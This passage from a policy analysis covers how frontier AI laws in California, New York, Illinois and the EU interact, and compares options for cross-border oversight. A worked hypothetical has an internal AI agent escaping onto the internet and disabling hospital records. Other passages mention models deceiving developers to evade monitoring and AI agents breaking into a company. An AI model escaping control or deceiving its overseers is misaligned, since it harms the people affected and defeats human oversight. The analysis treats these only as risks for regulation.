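President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. It sought a "minimally burdensome" national standard instead of "50 discordant State ones" (quoted in DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states.

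An executive order cannot cancel a state law. An agency can override one when Congress has given it that power, so the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that has contested each federal move since then, goes slightly too far in arguing that no president or agency can do so (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). But no statute clearly gives any agency that power over frontier models. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, and *Ross* removed one of its simplest arguments.

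The main court fight has been over Colorado's AI law, which Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats as the test case. The law covers AI that helps make decisions about individuals, such as whom to hire, so a ruling on it would not necessarily settle any questions about SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

Congress could settle the matter by statute. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would freeze state laws on AI development and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). The draft separates development from use, much as Frazier does. House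 Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it. Twice-yearly audits would be stricter than anything the states require, so the draft would probably strengthen oversight of those four companies while weakening protection elsewhere.

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed any such law, and the three state laws stood. Democrats won the November midterm elections. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects states to keep passing AI laws but thinks the election result could bring a federal standard.

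For frontier safety, the three state laws look more like a national standard than a patchwork, because they share nearly all their definitions. DWT calls them substantially harmonized and a de facto national standard, and Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework". The White House, however, told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would harm American innovation, and the law firm Skadden also describes a patchwork (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reports, and leading developers are unlikely to give that up to avoid writing a safety framework.

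### The state laws beside the EU's

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | More than 10^26 calculations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25, as a presumption |
| Revenue needed for the full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Link to the territory | None stated | Model developed, deployed or operating there | The same, but stated only for registration | Model placed on the EU market |
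| Safety framework | Public; company must follow it | Public; company must follow it | The same, from 2028 | Goes to the AI Office under the Code of Practice |
| Model used only inside the company | Covered | Covered | Covered | Disputed |
| First incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
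| Outside checks | None required | None required | Yearly audit from 2028 | Commission can evaluate the model |
| Largest main fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025; Commission can enforce since August 2026 |

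The state laws differ most from the EU's in their fines. For a developer with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. The state laws rely more on publicity, since outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published framework and alert the attorney general. They are easier to enforce than EU fines against a company like Clearview, because most of the defendants are American and cannot avoid US courts.

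### One incident under every law

Suppose an American developer with annual revenue of $2 billion has offices in San Francisco, New York and Chicago and sells its models in Europe. It uses a new, unreleased model, trained with more than 10^26 calculations, as an agent to maintain the company's software. One night the agent gets out onto the internet and disables patient records at hospitals in Chicago and Lyon. A patient in Lyon dies because staff cannot see a drug allergy on record. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the developer's engineers discover that their agent caused it.

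The three states count this as a critical safety incident because the company lost control of a frontier model and someone died, even though the death was in France and the model was not on sale. A cautious company would assume that the EU's AI Act covers the model too.

| Deadline | Who must hear from the developer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | A suitable authority, such as the police, under all three state laws | Only if patients are still in imminent danger |
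| Wednesday 3 March | EU AI Office | Only if the disruption of the hospitals is serious and irreversible |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York and Illinois | Critical safety incident |
| Saturday 6 March | EU AI Office | Serious cybersecurity breach |
| Thursday 11 March | EU AI Office | Death of a person |
| Tuesday 16 March | California | Critical safety incident |

A developer that sends one report to every authority by Tuesday morning meets all these deadlines. California and New York ask for the date, a short description, the reason the event counts as an incident and whether it involved internal use. Illinois asks for much the same, and the EU also asks about possible corrective measures. One document could cover all of this, and the state laws expressly allow the company to correct it later. Filing in several places takes little work compared with investigating the incident.

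None of the four laws forbids anything that another requires, so there is no true conflict in the sense of *Hartford Fire*. The developer can satisfy California's slower deadline by meeting New York's faster one.

Suppose instead that both hospitals restore their records in a week, nobody is hurt and the damage comes to $20 million. The three states would then require a report only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU could still count the event as a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July was similar, with no reported injuries and no sign of losses near $1 billion. OpenAI reported it to the EU, but SB 53 would probably have required a report to California only if the agents' behaviour met that deception test.

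California and New York cover internal models but define incidents narrowly, while the EU defines incidents more broadly but may not cover internal models. A company subject to all three laws therefore needs to watch for incidents involving internal models as well as the wider range of incidents the EU covers. In this example, overlapping jurisdiction adds some paperwork but also makes it more likely that some authority hears about a failure.

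### One framework for several governments

Developers' documents suggest that one safety process can serve several governments, although companies may publish more than one text. In December 2025 Anthropic, which had already signed the EU's Code of Practice, published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. It describes how the company handles the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by its own models and loss of control. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

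SB 53 punishes a developer for breaking its own framework, so each ambitious promise in that document becomes a possible violation. The safest course for a company is to include only what the law requires, word it vaguely, and keep more ambitious goals elsewhere. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework promised for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI disagreed with that reading of its framework. Illinois's audits should help here, because from 2028 someone outside the company will have to say whether it did what it promised.

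In August 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The states only let their officials accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of their own if the federal rules are at least as strict, and Illinois also requires equivalent audits. None of them does this for European law. The federal process for reviewing frontier models is hard to use as a substitute for state rules because the administration has not published its framework.

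States could also share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, as Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. New York's Act lets DIGIT send incident reports to "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign regulator. California and Illinois list only their own officials and the federal government as permitted recipients. If DIGIT reads New York's phrase broadly, it could warn the health ministry in E about a model that E has no power to investigate.

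A real conflict is more likely between Washington and Brussels than among the states. The two would conflict if the European Commission asked for a model's weights and the US Commerce Department forbade the developer to send them abroad. A state law would usually give way in such a conflict. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, and it lets companies redact published documents to protect national security.

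## Sharing and resisting jurisdiction: agreements, certificates and retaliation

The US and the EU could conflict unintentionally over a model's weights, because each applies its own law. A government can also create such a conflict on purpose by forbidding its companies to obey a foreign order. Britain and the EU have both done this in response to American laws, and since 2025 American politicians have been looking for ways to do the same in response to European laws. Other governments have agreed to rely on one another's regulators, and several proposals would extend such cooperation to AI.

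### Laws against obeying foreign orders

American antitrust law lets plaintiffs recover three times their losses. In the 1970s the American company Westinghouse sued uranium producers from several countries, including Britain, over an alleged price cartel. Parliament responded with the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980. Under the Act, a minister can forbid people doing business in Britain to comply with a foreign measure on international trade, or to hand over documents, if the measure threatens British trading interests. British courts may not enforce foreign judgments for multiple damages, and a British company that has paid one can sue in Britain to recover the amount above the actual loss.

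Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act in 1982. President Reagan had tried to stop a Soviet gas pipeline by extending American export controls to foreign companies that used American technology. The British government ordered four companies not to comply, and the engineering firm John Brown shipped its turbines. The US penalised the firm but lifted the pipeline controls that November. The Act helped, though France and other allies had also resisted the controls.

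The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids European companies to comply with the listed laws unless the Commission gives permission, and lets them recover damages they have to pay under those laws. It worked fairly well as a bargaining tool. The EU also brought a case at the World Trade Organization, and reached a settlement with the United States in 1998. American presidents kept suspending the right to sue foreign companies over property confiscated in Cuba until Donald Trump allowed the lawsuits in 2019.

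The statute has had much less influence on companies. After the US restored its Iran sanctions in 2018, the EU added them to the list, but large companies such as the French oil producer Total left Iran anyway. Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States, cut off the Hamburg branch of an Iranian bank. In 2021 the European Court of Justice held that if the evidence suggests a company was obeying American sanctions, the company must show it had another reason. This gives companies with more to lose in America a strong reason to find another explanation. But the Court also told judges to weigh the losses a company would suffer from keeping the customer.

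An AI developer's home country would be better placed to block foreign demands for evidence, because it could prosecute a developer that disobeyed its ban. If the United States banned developers from giving the European Commission model weights or internal test results, a developer could not obey both the ban and a Commission demand for them, but the Commission would not have to withdraw its demand. In 1987 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a French law against handing over evidence did not stop American judges from demanding it from French companies. European judges could treat an American blocking law the same way.

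### American retaliation since 2025

In February 2025 President Trump told officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or rules burdened American companies. That August he threatened to restrict those countries' access to American chips. The clearest success was in Canada, which dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after he broke off trade talks over it. The EU kept its digital laws. A tax is easy to give up in a trade deal because the government loses only money.

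In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and campaigners against online hate and disinformation. The bans penalized people who had supported or worked on the rules, but a month later the Commission opened its case over Grok, and it later fined Google and started enforcing the AI Act. The EU did postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but European companies had also asked for a delay, so it is unclear how much American pressure contributed.

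American legislators have also proposed laws to resist foreign regulation. A House bill, the No Censors on Our Shores Act, would let the government bar or deport foreign officials involved in censoring Americans. In April it was awaiting a vote, according to Preston Byrne's *U.S. Web Censorship Shield Law Tracker* (2026). Byrne, who represents 4chan against Ofcom, promoted the best-known state bill, the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Guaranteeing Rights Against Novel International Tyranny and Extortion (GRANITE) Act* (2026). It would have stopped the state's courts and officials from enforcing foreign judgments based on censorship laws, and let people sue the foreign governments behind them.

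Courts would have had to presume such a law unconstitutional unless the foreign regulator proved otherwise by clear and convincing evidence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Wyoming's GRANITE Act Hints at Global Speech Battle to Come*. The bill would have barred state employees from helping with foreign requests for evidence. Damages would have been $1 million per violation or 10 percent of the defendant's US-related revenue, whichever was greater (Byrne, 2026, *The Diet GRANITE Act*). The Wyoming House passed the bill 46 to 12, but the Senate ran out of time. Senators had doubted that a state could allow lawsuits against foreign governments when a federal statute gives those governments immunity. Byrne has since drafted a version without the right to sue foreign governments, and Wyoming legislators may try again in 2027.

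A federal bill with the same name appeared in August 2026. It would bar every American court from enforcing a foreign judgment, fine, order or demand that applies a foreign censorship law, according to the R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026). It would also let an American company sue a foreign regulator for a ruling that the regulator's demand is unenforceable in the United States, which 4chan had tried and failed to get. The company could not claim damages or seize foreign assets, according to the Swedish blog post *GRANITE ACT* (Alexandersson, 2026). The bill was still a proposal on 18 November, when Inserra (2026) argued for it in *The GRANITE Act*, on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

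The federal bill would change little for large AI developers even if it passed. American courts already refuse to enforce most foreign fines, and Alexandersson points out that regulators can still reach big platforms through their European subsidiaries. The bill covers only censorship, so it would probably not affect foreign requirements to test a model or protect its weights.

### Asking another country to act first

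Competition authorities have had the same quarrels over jurisdiction and found a partial remedy. In 1991 the United States and the European Commission agreed to notify each other of cases that affected the other's interests, coordinate where possible and consider each other's interests before acting. The agreement also introduced positive comity. If conduct in Europe harms American interests, the American authorities can ask the Commission to act against it under European law, and the Commission can ask for the same in return. The authority that receives the request decides whether to act, and the one that made it can still bring its own case.

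A second agreement in 1998 strengthened this by setting out when the requesting side would normally suspend its own investigation. It did not cover mergers, and neither agreement prevented the clash over General Electric's proposed merger with Honeywell.

Formal requests have been extremely rare. In 1997 the US Justice Department asked the Commission to investigate whether European airlines were withholding information from Sabre, an American flight booking system, to favour Amadeus, a rival system they partly owned. The Commission brought charges against Air France in 1999 and closed the case in 2000, after the airline agreed to treat Sabre fairly. Sabre got a remedy from an authority that could search Air France's offices, but it took three years. Day-to-day cooperation between officials has mattered more than formal requests.

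In the hospital example, positive comity would suit country E, where the developer has no customers to lose. E could send its evidence to the regulator in A and ask for an investigation, and A could demand the developer's internal records. But A can apply only its own law, so the request would achieve nothing if A has no law against releasing a model with weak safeguards. E also has little to offer in return, whereas the Americans and Europeans could each punish the other's companies if cooperation failed.

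### Relying on another country's inspections

In aviation and medicines, regulators sometimes accept each other's work to avoid repeating it. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the American and European aviation authorities rely heavily on each other's approval of aircraft. The authority in the manufacturer's home country does most of the checking, and the other reviews selected points. Since 2019, American and European medicine regulators have relied on each other's inspections of factories for human medicines. Before that, the Americans had to assess the inspectors of every EU country. Each side still decides for itself whether patients may use a drug.

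A mistake by the home authority can then spread to every country that relies on it. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved Boeing's 737 MAX, and Europe largely accepted its findings. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Because recognition was a default that Europe could withdraw, the European authority was able to ground the aircraft a day before the Americans did and do its own review before letting it fly again.

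For AI, this arrangement would let the European Commission accept tests that American officials had supervised, and vice versa. The Commission would first have to know what those officials test for, but the US government has not published its framework for reviewing frontier models. Ansari notes that no jurisdiction can build shared certification authorities or mutual recognition alone.

### Certifying countries

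The most detailed plan for making a home country regulate its developers is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager of the University of Oxford and colleagues. The paper proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards with its members and certify countries whose laws and regulators met them. Each government would supervise its own companies. The organisation would not inspect them, so they would not have to show their secrets to foreign officials.

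Member countries would enforce the standards through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country, and could also stop exporting inputs such as specialised chips to that country. A country might have to adopt both restrictions to get its own certificate, so each new member would add to the pressure on countries outside the system.

One proposal for regulating AI across borders borrows from existing international bodies that have no police of their own. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how governments supervise airlines, and the United States can stop a badly supervised country's airlines from adding US flights. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, lists countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat customers from those countries more cautiously.

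In the hospital example, the plan would give the duty to prevent the attack to A, the only country that can order tests before any release and punish a developer that skips them. D and E would not have to show that the release had direct or substantial effects on them, because A would have accepted the standard in advance.

The import rule would be hard to apply because customs officers can inspect a shipment of pork but cannot see whether an engineer used an AI model to design a machine part. As more companies use AI, the rule would cover almost everything an uncertified country sells. A rule limited to AI services would be easier to apply, but it would miss open-weight models that people download for free. A poor country that builds no models might also fail certification, and lose its exports, because it has no AI regulator. The standards would have to be less strict for countries like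 E than for countries like A.

### Sharing test results

Government institutes that test AI models already work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Christoph (2026) proposes in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that the network's members agree on the minimum contents of a test report. The report would give the exact model version, how much access the testers had, how they tried to draw out dangerous abilities, which statistical tests they used and which dangers they looked for.

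A regulator in Tokyo could then read a report written for the EU's AI Office and decide whether the testing was good enough for Japan. The countries would not need to share safety standards or promise to accept one another's decisions. Christoph warns that without a common format, a developer may have to prepare five different packages for five regulators, and that few testers are qualified to do the work.

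This is the least ambitious of the AI proposals and probably the easiest to achieve, partly because the United States is already a member. Each regulator would enforce its own law, and countries outside the network would face no penalty. But the format would not require anyone to run a test or give E access to confidential reports.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

After the summer's intrusions by AI agents, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint appeal on 21 September 2026. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined at the launch, including the president of the European Commission, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The number of countries reached 26 within days, but neither the United States nor China had joined, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden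 Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a leaders' statement published by the President of the Republic of Finland, asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models reach certain levels of capability.

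The text describes an institution that would monitor AI but would not necessarily have power to punish anyone. It does not say who would fund the institution, who would decide whether a model had reached a threshold, or what would happen to a country that refused inspectors. Leaving these questions open probably made it easier to get signatures from governments as different as Germany, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

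The campaign has since sought commitments from companies too. On 9 November, in Paris, Finland joined other governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies in pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and share warnings of serious incidents (Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*). A developer can make such a pledge without waiting for its home government, but can also withdraw it later.

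### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain was not among the first signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call, but on 12 November it agreed to work with Norway on AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" that year.

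*Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for AI. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The fourth guardrail, that AI must serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors, is so broad that almost any government could claim to meet it.

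Burnham told members of parliament on 30 November that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories, according to the transcript in Liam Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, was to publish draft standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December. Burnham has also offered other countries the institute's help. That help could matter to E even if the Compact fails, since E has no experts of its own.

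The G20 cannot compel anyone. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, argues that the language it agrees on still matters because governments cite it when they regulate at home. This seems to take time, judging by the G20's earlier AI principles. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, examined 13 documents that international bodies issued between 2018 and August 2025, including the G20's, and only the EU's AI Act had binding rules in force. Eighteen countries and the EU had signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI, but none had ratified it by March 2026.

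The existing models and the proposals differ most in what happens to a country that refuses to take part.

| Arrangement | Who sets the rule | Who enforces it | A country that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-EU antitrust agreement, 1991 | Each side, in its own law | The authority that receives the request, if it agrees | Cannot use the procedure |
| Mutual recognition of inspections | Each regulator, after assessing the other | Mainly the regulator where the factory or designer is | Its products face full inspection abroad |
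| Certification of countries | A new international organisation and its members | Each government at home; other members through trade | Loses exports to members and possibly its supply of chips |
| Shared AI test reports | The safety institutes, for the format only | Each regulator, under its own law | No penalty |
| Finnish and Norwegian call | Governments and a possible new institution | Undecided | No penalty; may join later |
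| Manchester Compact | G20 governments, starting from British drafts | Undecided; the G20 cannot compel | No penalty |

### Why a leading country would join

The countries with the most advanced AI developers have the least obvious reason to accept these arrangements. They already have power over the companies, and a shared rule would let other countries influence how they use it. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reports that President Trump rejects the global rules Burnham wants. Before a G20 meeting in September 2026, a White House official said that the United States would ask members not to create new institutions for governing AI, according to the same article. China proposed its own world AI organisation in 2025, with Shanghai as its likely seat. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a comment for the think tank Chatham House, concludes that Britain needs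 the support of both the United States and China.

Trager and colleagues propose making it expensive for a country to stay out. Whether that works depends on how much of the country's foreign profit comes from the participating countries. Suppose country A's developers make $10 billion a year in profit abroad, and meeting the common standard would cost them $1 billion. Countries that supply 5 percent of that profit can threaten to cut off only $500 million, so A is better off outside. Countries that supply 30 percent can threaten to cut off $3 billion, which is enough if A believes they will carry out the threat.

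But A can retaliate. Canada dropped a tax on American technology companies within two days of the United States breaking off trade talks, and a ban on American goods would provoke much stronger retaliation. The threat to withhold chips is also weak against the United States, which already controls the supply of the best ones. The plan looks more convincing if the United States or China joins first and then helps put pressure on the other.

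Christoph relies on cost instead, much as in the Brussels effect, so the home government would not have to agree. He concedes that the argument works best for countries that import AI, because a country with ambitions in the industry may prefer to build its own system of checks, even if it costs more.

The MP Liam Byrne asked Burnham whether the laboratories would accept his principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its safety work. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed because they worried that AI was speeding up without "guardrails", a word he borrowed from President Trump. But companies can sincerely want common rules and still resist the checks that would show whether they follow them.

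The better argument for joining is that a leading country can also be an affected country. OpenAI's agents broke into an American company, and the US government had no way to recall Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model. A rule that bound Chinese developers would protect American hospitals, and China would gain in the same way from a rule that bound American developers. Each would give up some freedom in return for limits on its rival.

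Each side of such a bargain needs proof that the other is keeping it. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring and controlling models in use, and judged that the necessary commercial technology already exists for fifteen. He found none adequate against a capable state that wanted to cheat. Both countries might therefore begin with promises that are easier to check, such as reporting incidents that have already crossed a border.

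Britain is seeking an international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although members of parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home. This avoids a quarrel with Washington while Burnham is building an AI defence partnership with the United States. But it leaves him without a threat like the European Commission's power to take a model off the market. By contrast, when the Americans and Europeans made their antitrust agreement in 1991, each could already fine the other's companies.
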